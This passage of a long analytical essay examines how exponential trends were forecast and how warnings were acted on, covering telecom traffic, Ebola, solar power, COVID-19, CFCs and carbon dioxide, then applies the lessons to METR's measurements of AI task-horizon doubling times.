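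Part of the error was applying the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. In 1997 the internet used 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and companies' private data lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40% a year. At those rates, and with the internet doubling annually, the total would grow about fourfold in four years, which is what happened. If the internet had doubled every 100 days, the total would have grown about 2,500-fold, so an investor who believed that claim could think even a 500-fold expansion was too small.

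According to a press report from the time of the crash, only 2.7% of installed American fibre was in use. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% a year over the previous two years, and most long-haul data carriers had gone bankrupt.

Veteran engineers at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, according to what members of a network operators' mailing list told Odlyzko years later (*Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*). They could see how much traffic other networks exchanged with theirs, but they kept quiet, partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the story helped them win budgets. Newcomers at small firms were more likely to believe it, because their own traffic sometimes did grow that fast. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, although AT&T's own researchers had published a figure of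 twofold.

Internet traffic was actually doubling every year, and its growth has slowed a great deal since. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) finds that traffic through internet exchanges, where networks connect to one another, grew by 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024. At those rates, it would double every three to four and a half years.

### Ebola in West Africa

In September 2014, combined Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, for the CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. The paper estimated that only two in five cases were being reported, which raised the projection to 1.4 million.

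By 25 January, Liberia, Sierra Leone and neighbouring Guinea had reported a combined 22,092 cases, according to *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015). The final count was 28,610. The projection of 550,000 is comparable to the January count because both exclude unreported cases, and it was about 25 times too high.

The CDC had been careful about what it claimed. Its model came within 9% of the reported cases in a test about two weeks ahead, and Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months. They also wrote that the higher figures, including the 1.4 million that people mostly remembered, would become "very unlikely" once governments delivered the aid they had just promised.

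### Was the Ebola forecast self-defeating?

Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, argue that the projection helped to stimulate a massive international response. Tom Frieden was the CDC's director, and Inger Damon had worked on the projection. They point out that the model's other scenario, in which governments acted urgently, was close to the actual figure. It projected 10,000–27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January, compared with an actual 8,500–24,000. If they are right, the high projection turned out wrong because people acted on it. Sandberg and colleagues would call that a success, since forecasts are meant to improve decisions.

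In Liberia, the dates are hard to reconcile with this account. Confirmed cases peaked in the first week of September, according to *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*. The CDC published its projection on 26 September, ten days after President Obama announced the main American deployment. Officials may have seen the figures before publication, but hardly early enough to cause a peak at the start of the month.

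In Sierra Leone, cases did not peak until late November, so the forecast could have made a difference there. But Sierra Leone contributed little to the projected total. Meltzer and colleagues expected it to have about 2,000 cases by the end of September, and cases there were doubling every 30–40 days. At that rate it would have reached 14,000–27,000 by 20 January. Nearly all of the remaining half a million projected cases were in Liberia, where growth had ended before the projection came out.

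Two other explanations fit the dates better. The first is that people were already reacting to the epidemic itself. In Lofa County, where Liberia's outbreak began, cases started falling towards the end of August. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* attributes much of this to the expansion of a treatment centre from 10 beds to 100. The government had also declared a state of emergency on 6 August, and it closed schools and markets. Liberians who stopped touching the dead at funerals had reason to fear the disease without seeing a projection from Atlanta.

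The second is that cases in most districts grew more slowly than exponentially from the start, as Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) found in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. In the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, this was true even before any large-scale control measures. Ebola spreads through close contact, mostly within families, so each cluster soon runs short of new people to infect. But new clusters kept starting elsewhere, which made the national totals look exponential. District figures became public only in November 2014, after the worst of the surge.

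It is still uncertain how much treatment contributed to the decline. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* estimates that without these facilities Liberia would have had about 9,100 more cases by the end of October, on top of the 6,525 it reported. But this estimate also comes from a model and depends on how fast the disease would otherwise have spread. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* concludes that no single factor explains the decline.

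The American building programme did little to end the epidemic in Liberia. Weekly cases there had fallen from more than 300 to under 100 by the time the first American-built centre opened in November, according to a Washington Post report republished by Central Maine. Stars and Stripes, citing The New York Times, reports that 11 American-built centres treated 28 patients in total and that nine of them treated none. Deploying the troops cost $360 million, not counting the cost of building and running the centres.

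The programme would also have struggled if the forecast had been right. The first centre opened nine weeks after Obama's announcement. If cases had kept doubling every 15–20 days, there would by then have been 9 to 18 times as many. Jeremy Konyndyk, who led the response at the US Agency for International Development, defended the centres by comparing them to fire stations, which a country needs because nobody knows where the next fire will start. That is a reasonable argument for some spare beds, and one centre did open just in time for a local outbreak in December, but it is a weaker argument for continuing to build most of the planned centres after cases had collapsed.

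A forecast can only have helped prevent the growth it predicted if growth slowed after people had time to respond to the forecast. The evidence that it helped is stronger if growth slowed most where people responded most. Forecasters can make this easier to check by publishing one projection with action and one without, and by listing the actions they have in mind, as the CDC did. The CDC's lower projection was accurate, but this is only modest evidence that its forecast helped slow the growth, because cases might have followed much the same path for other reasons.

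### Solar power and the opposite mistake

In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that capacity would reach 244 GW by 2030. Capacity reached that level in 2016. The projection implied a doubling time of about six years, but capacity doubled every 2.3 years on average and passed 2,200 GW by the end of 2024. The world installed about 600 GW in 2024 alone, more than twice the total the IEA had projected for 2030.

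The agency raised its figures in later editions, but through most of the 2010s its main scenarios still showed yearly installations staying near their current level or falling. The energy analyst Nat Bullard calculated that actual installations typically beat its five-year forecasts by 235% over most of that decade.

The IEA replies that these are scenarios, not predictions, and show what would happen under policies that governments have adopted or announced. The CDC could make the same defence, which is fair but incomplete. Governments kept adding policies, and the price of solar panels fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total ever produced. Cheaper panels made further subsidies more affordable and eventually made many unnecessary. By holding policy nearly constant, the IEA left out much of what was driving the growth. American utilities faced the reverse in the 1970s, when each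 new power station pushed electricity prices up.

This error caused no bankruptcies as visible as those of the telecom crash, so its damage is harder to measure. A country that believed the projections would have had more reason to order coal plants that last 40 years and less reason to strengthen its grid for solar power.

Solar growth may now be slowing. Industry estimates put new installations in 2025 at around 650 GW, only about a tenth more than the year before, after China ended guaranteed prices for new projects. The research firm BloombergNEF then forecast a slight fall for 2026. Yearly predictions that growth is about to level off will eventually be right, but they were of little use to someone planning in 2010.

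### Which trends do people remember?

Neither the failures nor the successes show how often extrapolation works, because people remember the dramatic cases. COVID-19, Moore's law, CFCs and carbon dioxide are famous because the growth lasted long enough to change the world. An outbreak that doubles four times and then dies out doesn't lead to a treaty or a public inquiry. Few people outside epidemiology could name the four earlier Ebola outbreaks in Congo and Uganda that Chowell and colleagues describe, where growth flattened within three or four rounds of infection.

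People can also select vivid examples to support the opposite view, that trends always end. They can cite the telecom bust and the cancelled reactors, which are remembered because investors lost so much money.

An unbiased sample would have to select trends using only their early data. For example, a researcher might take every quantity in a fixed set of old statistical yearbooks that had doubled at a steady rate at least three times, and follow all of them for the next five doubling times. The researcher would also need to write down in advance what counts as the end of a trend, and to keep discontinued series, since people often stop measuring things that no longer grow. To study warnings as well as trends, the sample would need to include the danger level that experts named at the time. No such study seems to exist for exponential trends in general.

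The closest available evidence comes from studies of technology. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, and tested several forecasting rules by hiding the later years and predicting them from the earlier ones. The most accurate rule was that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, as in Moore's law, was almost as accurate.

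Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used a similar collection in 2016 to work out how far such forecasts tend to miss. In the simplest version of their model, a technology's cost falls at a constant average rate, with random shocks that never wash out. If someone has m years of data and forecasts τ years ahead, the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

Errors in extrapolating a technology trend come from future shocks and from not knowing the true average rate of change. With ten years of data, a typical error ten years ahead is about four times as large as one year ahead. A forecaster can extend the trend for a few years with some confidence, but should give a wide range for forecasts that look much further ahead than the record goes back.

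These studies are better evidence than a list of famous cases, but they also suffer from selection bias. People mostly collect long price records for products that succeeded, and Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no clear improvement. They measured the size of forecasting errors, not how long each trend lasted.

If we know only a trend's age, we could assume that we are observing it at a random moment in its life. It would then have an even chance of lasting at least as long again, and a 95% chance of continuing for between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. For a ten-year-old trend, that range is three months to almost four centuries. Sandberg and colleagues accept such reasoning for the date of a turning point if the starting date is known, but they advise caution. Because the range is so wide, knowing what drives the particular trend is far more useful.

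## What separates warnings that were acted on from those that were not?

The cost of acting best distinguishes the warnings that were acted on from those that were not. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in spray cans, which had cheap substitutes, but not in refrigerators, which had none. Yet cost cannot explain why New Zealand shut down most of its economy at 205 known cases of COVID-19. Other common explanations, such as misjudged growth or lack of experience, also fit only some cases. None of these decision-makers had committed in advance to act when a measure reached a stated level, so these cases don't show whether such triggers work. In other cases where triggers were set, officials have followed some and ignored others.

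### Six cases side by side

The last row applies the same test as before: a costly decision, taken before the harm forced one.

| | Taiwan and South Korea, COVID-19 | New Zealand, COVID-19 | Britain, COVID-19, March 2020 | Intel, processor heat | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | A few days | A few days | About 3 days | About 2.5 years | About 6 years until 1974, then uneven | About 33 years (excess in the air) |
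| Response delay | Days, shortened by testing | About 9 days | 9 days for cases, about 14 for intensive care | About 4 years | Years to replace, decades to leave the air | About 40 years |
| Link from indicator to harm | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Indirect and disputed | Indirect, size uncertain |
| Cost of acting, and who bore it | Moderate: travellers, patients and their contacts | High: everyone | High: everyone | High: Intel | Low: a few producers and their customers | High: all users of fossil fuels |
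| Substitute | Testing and tracing in place of lockdown | None ready | None ready | Several cores, which needed new software | Ready for sprays, in development for other uses | Few and expensive until the 2010s |
| Authority to act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | National; worldwide only by treaty | National; worldwide only by treaty |
| Previous experience | SARS and MERS | Almost none | Plans for mitigation only | A similar crisis in the 1980s | None | The ozone treaty |
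| Trigger agreed in advance | No | No | No | No | No, but regular reviews from 1990 | No |
| Acted on? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late | No | Yes, in 1978 and 1987 | Rarely |

Several of these rows do not explain much. Britain and Taiwan faced the same virus, so the speed of growth does not explain why Taiwan acted two months before Britain. Time pressure does not explain much either, because Intel and the governments dealing with carbon dioxide had the most room to act and made the least use of it. On the figures used for each case, the latest safe moment to act came at about 13% of the danger level for COVID-19, 33% for processor heat and 43% for carbon dioxide.

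Decision-makers do not always act, even when they have the authority to and the trend is directly linked to harm. British ministers and Intel's managers could act without asking anyone, and nobody doubted that infections or heat would do damage. Governments did act on CFCs, although the link to harm was disputed and a worldwide limit needed a treaty.

### The gap between warning and response

In each of these cases someone gave a useful warning before the harm arrived. The CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) describes a set of case studies that distinguishes Type A failures, in which an intelligence service does not detect and communicate a threat, from Type B failures, in which policymakers receive the warning and do not act. Intel's failure was Type B. Britain's was a mixture, because ministers had plenty of warning in February but had the wrong doubling time in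 March.

*The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examines the same gap between warning and response in efforts to prevent wars. Specialists in that field agree that prevention has little chance without early warning. But accepting a warning usually means having to make an unpleasant decision, which gives leaders a reason to keep doubting it.

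Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study management, call the result a predictable surprise. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, Bazerman defines this as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had the information needed to anticipate it. He groups the causes as cognitive, organisational and political. He warns that people asked to explain such a failure usually name a single cause, and that removing one cause leaves the others in place. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises Watkins and Bazerman's proposed remedy as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation.

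The weakness of this work is hindsight. Bazerman's main examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. Reports of lax airport screening and of a 1994 plot to fly an airliner into the Eiffel Tower were easy to pick out after the attacks, but beforehand officials had to find them among reports of many other threats, most of which came to nothing.

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe "creeping crises", threats that build up over time while attention to them comes and goes. They point out that dealing with an early symptom can make people lose interest while the underlying threat keeps growing. However, their definition includes only threats that authorities have "insufficiently addressed". This excludes threats that governments handled well, so creeping crises alone cannot show what successful governments did differently.

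### Misjudged growth and unseen harm

Teichman and Zamir expect the law to respond late to exponential growth because people underestimate it. Britain's mistake about the doubling time in March 2020 partly fits this theory, although it came from poor data rather than intuition. Carbon dioxide fits worst, because forecasters in the 1970s overestimated the growth of emissions and governments still did very little. New Zealand also fits poorly, since its prime minister announced a lockdown while using much the same mistaken doubling time as Britain. An error about growth seems to matter most when a government has already decided to act and is only choosing the date.

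Perhaps people need to see the harm before they act. One of Bazerman's cognitive causes is that people don't want to invest in preventing a problem that they have neither experienced nor seen vividly. Boin and colleagues give the example of AIDS, which the Reagan administration began to treat as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Intel also changed course only after customers had seen how hot its new processor ran.

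The United States banned CFC sprays before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, so visible harm is not always necessary for action. New Zealand is a weaker example. It locked down before anyone there had died of COVID-19, but people had seen television coverage of Italy's hospitals filling up. People in Britain had seen it too, so visible harm elsewhere is not enough by itself to prompt early action.

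### When acting is cheap

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of 14 hazards including asbestos, radiation and CFCs, describes the costs of prevention as usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign to someone, and the costs of doing nothing as vaguer, more widely spread and later. If that is right, early action should be most common where prevention costs little, and most of the cases in the table fit this. Taiwan and South Korea had cheaper measures than a lockdown. Chipmakers followed Moore's law, which made them money, but put off dealing with heat.

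Comparisons within a single case are better evidence because they hold more circumstances constant. The American ban on CFC sprays did not cover refrigerators, although the gases, the science and the regulator were the same. The British government delayed new restrictions against the Alpha variant, but a few months later, in 2021, it readily extended existing ones against Delta.

New Zealand fits this explanation least well, because its government imposed a very expensive lockdown on nearly all its voters in an election year. India's lockdown cost even more, but much of that cost fell on migrant workers who had little say in the decision.

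The cost of acting also depends partly on whether anyone acts, so explaining action by its low cost can be circular. The ozone treaty made replacements for CFCs cheaper by guaranteeing a market for them, as subsidies later did for solar panels. Anyone who concludes in hindsight that the treaty was easy is relying on prices that the treaty helped lower.

People also give extra weight to harm from their own actions. In an experiment that Bazerman describes, participants considered a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine whose side effects would kill fewer. Many refused to accept even one death from the vaccine. A minister who orders a lockdown is in a similar position, because voters will blame the minister for the closed shops but may blame the virus for the deaths.

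### Experience and advice

Taiwan and South Korea were prepared for Covid-19 because they had set up offices, laws and laboratories after earlier epidemics. At Intel, past experience had the opposite effect. Its engineers remembered how the industry had escaped the heat crisis of the 1980s and expected another solution to appear. A crisis that ended well can make people wait longer the next time. Britain delayed again in the autumn of 2020, six months after its first wave, so even a recent and painful experience may not be enough to make decision-makers act early.

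Another explanation is that advisers may leave out options they expect leaders to reject, so leaders never have to decide on them. The British modellers, for example, spent too little time on lockdowns because they doubted that politicians would accept one. Revelle's panel on carbon dioxide may have done something similar in 1965, when it did not propose burning less fuel.

The lack of a known alternative cannot have been the main obstacle in Britain's second Covid wave, when advisers recommended a short lockdown and the government chose weaker measures. Intel's researchers had also published the alternative to faster processors five years before the company adopted it. Sometimes an adviser has to do more than propose an option. Teichman and Zamir report that the mayor of New York put off closing the city's schools in March 2020 until his head of disease control threatened to resign.

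### Do false alarms wear out trust?

A government that acts on every warning will sometimes be wrong, and people may then ignore the next warning. How often it is wrong depends on what counts as a false alarm. For the second volume of the European study, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and accepted only four as genuine false alarms (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*). In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

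Their definition counts a warning as a false alarm only if a government took regulatory action and later evidence shows, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine, even though vaccination fell in Britain as the claim frightened parents. Four out of 88 is a share of alleged false alarms, so it does not measure what share of all warnings are false.

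A smaller count comes closer to answering that. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reports that he examined 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. The two counts are compatible, because many warnings can be false even if few of the false ones lead to regulation. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference to how often warnings were right.

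One of the four genuine false alarms shows how a long response delay can push a government into acting on weak evidence. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one died. Officials had no exponential trend to extrapolate and relied on the resemblance and on theories that major flu epidemics return at regular intervals.

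An adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others thought distributing it at that point would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before massive outbreaks began. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million Americans. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

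Mazur argues that false alarms damage regulators' credibility and make the next risk harder to handle. This is plausible, but counting false alarms does not test it. In 2009 British planners gave a worst case of 65,000 deaths from another swine flu, which then killed fewer than 500 people in the country. Perhaps this made a "reasonable worst case" easier to discount in 2020, though that would be hard to prove. The strongest evidence against Mazur's argument is the case of CFCs. Official estimates of ozone loss shrank until 1984, which made the earlier warning look exaggerated, yet governments agreed on a treaty three years later.

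### How much can six cases prove?

The table has eight possible causes and six cases. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 256 combinations, and the six cases cover at most six of them. The cases are also not independent, since three belong to the same pandemic and climate negotiators had the ozone treaty as a model. Some of the causes also occur together. South Korea had experience, a substitute and a lower cost, and its experience had produced the other two.

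A few cases are enough to disprove a claim that some condition is always necessary for early action. New Zealand shows that a government can act early without previous experience, and the spray ban shows that it can act before anyone has measured harm. But these cases cannot show that experience or visible harm makes no difference on average. They also cannot show how likely a new warning is to succeed, because famous cases are a biased sample. In every case in the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, action came too late. PreventionWeb notes that the second volume includes five stories about the benefits of responding quickly, which reduces the bias a little. Nobody has a good estimate of whether governments more often do too little or too much.

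### Replacing intuition with rules

Teichman and Zamir want to rely less on politicians' intuitions and more on data, models and expert bodies. They cite an April 2020 survey that asked experts and the public how many coronavirus infections the United Kingdom would have by the end of the year. The experts' median guess was 4 million and the public's was 250,000. The actual number was about 6.4 million, so the experts' guess was too low by less than one doubling and the public's by almost five.

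Teichman and Zamir's main example of a suitable institution is Britain's Climate Change Committee. A 2008 law set it up to advise on a long-term emissions target and a "carbon budget" for each five-year period, but elected politicians still make the final decision. Teichman and Zamir also worry that judges may strike down early measures as disproportionate because the threat still looks small. They concede that models can reflect the biases of the people who build them.

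Better forecasts would help most where a bad forecast caused the delay. They would not have helped in Britain's second Covid wave, when ministers rejected good advice. A trigger, meaning a threshold for action set in advance, is meant for that situation, because decision-makers commit to acting while the drawbacks of acting are still some way off. Farmers have long used triggers for pest control, and AI companies have written similar thresholds into their safety policies.

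A more flexible rule adjusts the response continuously. van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, borrowed one from industrial control engineering. Let z be the logarithm of the measured cases or hospital patients, r the target on the same scale, and e = r − z the gap between them. The rule sets the change in permitted social activity, v, as

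v(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ

Kp and Ki are constants that set how strongly the rule reacts. When cases are above the target, e is negative and activity has to fall. The integral adds up past gaps, so restrictions keep tightening while cases stay too high. The rule uses logarithms, so it still works with constant under-reporting.

In simulations, the rule kept the epidemic under control when each infected person initially infected between 1.04 and 5.18 others, and when people took between 4 and 28 days to reach hospital. Acting on 2-day-old test results instead of 14-day-old hospital figures led to fewer infections and, on average, lighter restrictions. A rule that reacts too strongly can make cases swing up and down. These results assume that a government applies the rule, which sceptics of triggers doubt.

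### Do officials follow their triggers?

Austin, Texas, acted on warnings through a system of alert stages tied to hospital admissions for COVID-19, which it adopted in May 2020. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* reports that hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200 that October, and the researchers advising the city lowered the triggers for the two strictest stages. Officials feared that the change would damage public trust, so they waited to announce it until admissions had begun to rise. They moved to the strictest stage on 23 December, then relaxed the rules on 9 February and 13 March 2021 as admissions fell below the agreed levels.

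Austin has a good record of following its rule in both directions, but this is only one city, and nobody knows how it would have fared without the system. The city also lacked full authority over restrictions. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* shows transmission rising within weeks of the state's decision to reopen in May 2020. When Austin restricted evening restaurant dining over the New Year, the state sued and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order.

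An indicator's level can mislead decision-makers. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, which modelled triggers for social distancing in Austin, warns that a nursing home outbreak could set off an unnecessary lockdown. Such an outbreak could also lead to an unmanageable surge while total admissions were still far below capacity.

In early March 2021, Germany's federal and state governments agreed on an "emergency brake" that would bring back restrictions wherever weekly infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people. When infections passed that level later in the month, several states declined to apply the brake in full. In April parliament wrote it into federal law so that it took effect automatically, and the constitutional court later upheld the law.

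The European Union's budget rules have the longest record. They limit deficits, debt and spending, but breaking one leads to a procedure instead of a fixed response, so they are weaker than a true trigger. Larch, Malzubris and Santacroce (2023) found that member states complied in just over half of cases, with large and lasting differences between countries. Compliance also rose and fell with the economy, giving a false sense of safety in good years. *Do National Fiscal Rules Support Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules?* (Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues) found that merely having a national rule as well did not seem to improve compliance. Compliance was higher where debt was low, perhaps because governments drop the rules when they most need them, or simply because governments that follow the rules end up with less debt.

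A government can revise a trigger level without trying to avoid acting on it. In October, two months before reaching its strictest stage, Austin made its trigger levels stricter because it had fewer beds. A government that finds a reason to raise the level only after reaching it deserves much more suspicion. Publishing the level, the response and the acceptable grounds for revision in advance would make it easier to tell justified revisions from evasion.

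## How far do these precedents apply to AI task horizons?

The precedents are a better guide to how people may respond to the AI trend than to the trend itself. Task horizons have been doubling every few months, so a response that takes years could easily come too late. But a task horizon is a test result, and people disagree about how much danger it indicates, whereas the infections counted in an epidemic were themselves the harm. Nobody knows what will end the growth in task horizons. Epidemics slow as they run out of people to infect, but AI systems may speed up the research that improves them.

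### Three estimates of the doubling time

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% task horizon, the length of task an AI system completes half the time, had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2024. It noted that the doubling time might have fallen to 3–5 months in 2024, though according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the later figures, only six data points supported this. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4 months. After METR added much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

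Over two years, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold. If a new law takes two years to have an effect, a government that expects a 7-month doubling time can wait to act until the indicator reaches 9% of the danger level, but one that expects a 3.6-month doubling time has to act by the time it reaches 1%.

Even people who follow the trend closely have used too long a doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast Cotra made in mid-January 2026, shortly before METR published its new estimate. The old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Five weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of a model released two and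 a half months earlier. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her forecast to over 100 hours. Her error was closer to that of the British advisers in March 2020, who extrapolated correctly from a doubling time that was too long, than to mistaking exponential growth for linear growth.

### How noisy are the measurements?

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's task horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a 4-month doubling time, growing from the low end to the high end would take more than a year. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and others that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running out of hard ones. Only 19 of its software tasks took people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For many of the longest tasks, METR had also estimated the human times rather than measuring them.

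METR's David Rein said on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and the newsletter Understanding AI, which reported his comment, concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged test nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November estimate supports the faster growth, and it is better evidence because it uses longer tasks.

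Other errors affect the horizons more than they affect the doubling time. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR reports that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Each of these changes equals only one or two months of growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that METR pays its human testers bonuses for speed, which makes tasks look shorter. But the testers don't know the projects, which makes tasks look longer than they would be for an experienced employee.

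An error can change the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. ErnestScribbler's other checks moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but he describes one such error that he could not test. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, its estimates of how long those tasks take would be too low relative to easier ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

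A more basic objection is that the method produces the straight line. According to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), the trend follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve, testing mainly models likely to set a record, and using the kind of task that developers are trying to improve on. This overstates the role of the logistic curve, which turns each additional success into a proportional rise in the horizon but doesn't determine how many months pass before the next success. The point about developers is harder to dismiss, since a company can train its models on similar tasks. A separate test of machine-learning ability gives some reassurance. *WeirdML time horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months between 2023 and early 2026, although AI systems, not people, estimated how long the tasks would take a human.

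The past doubling time is therefore fairly well established, but it isn't enough to predict the future trend. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth models to METR's data. All four fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### What does a longer horizon mean?

Nguyen and Fithian, whose October 2026 reanalysis did not dispute the exponential growth, warn against assuming that difficulty will keep rising with task length in the same way. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, and the same could be true of tasks that take weeks. If so, a small improvement in ability would produce a huge jump in the horizon. If difficulty instead rose steeply with task length, horizons could stall while AI kept improving.

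Researchers have also used METR's data to study whether AI systems tend to fail early or late in a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk of failure was the same for each minute a task would take a human. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk declines as a task goes on, because success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant risk implied. That would matter for extrapolation, since a system that got through the first day of a project would then probably finish it.

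*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data cannot support this conclusion. Suppose there are two kinds of task, equally common. An AI system has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on one kind and a 10% chance on the other. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The risk never changes within any task, but the second hour looks much safer than the first, with 82% success instead of 50%, because most of the tasks that reach it are the easier kind.

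Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao found evidence against a falling risk, but that evidence depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. None of this affects the doubling time, but it means that a long horizon on METR's test is weak evidence about how AI systems would perform on projects far longer than any they have tried.

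AI systems may not have to handle such projects whole. Cotra points out that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging job among themselves, but can usually split a month of work. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a large software project while others did the pieces. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself be a two-month task. But if it worked even partly, AI systems could complete very long projects before anyone measured a very long task horizon.

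### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. METR scored each task on 16 features that make real work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8. The tasks have clear instructions, need little outside knowledge, and can be marked by a program. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

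In the November update, METR also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers also asked models to design new tests of AI, and rated the designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The ratings improved, but two are too few to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

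Results from real office work are less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models work from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he found, the extrapolations gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. (The longer horizons are his estimates from Epoch AI's index, not METR's measurements.)

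A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the extrapolated level 18 months late. The growth rate therefore matters more than the gap. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Slower growth would be a serious problem for anyone relying on METR's trend, but four months is little more than one doubling time, which is too short to establish a different rate. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no system could complete more than 80% of them.

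METR has also tried to measure how AI affects real work, and in an early trial it slowed experienced programmers down. A follow-up suggested that newer models speed them up considerably, but METR no longer trusts the method because some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. The results therefore probably understate the benefit.

### The comparison with early 2020

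In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, compared AI with the pandemic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Many people hoped that if AI developed gradually, institutions would learn from smaller problems, notice the warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. Krakovna pointed out that institutions had all these advantages with COVID-19, including practice with SARS, and most wasted them. She was comparing institutions rather than growth curves, so her argument doesn't depend on METR's measurements.

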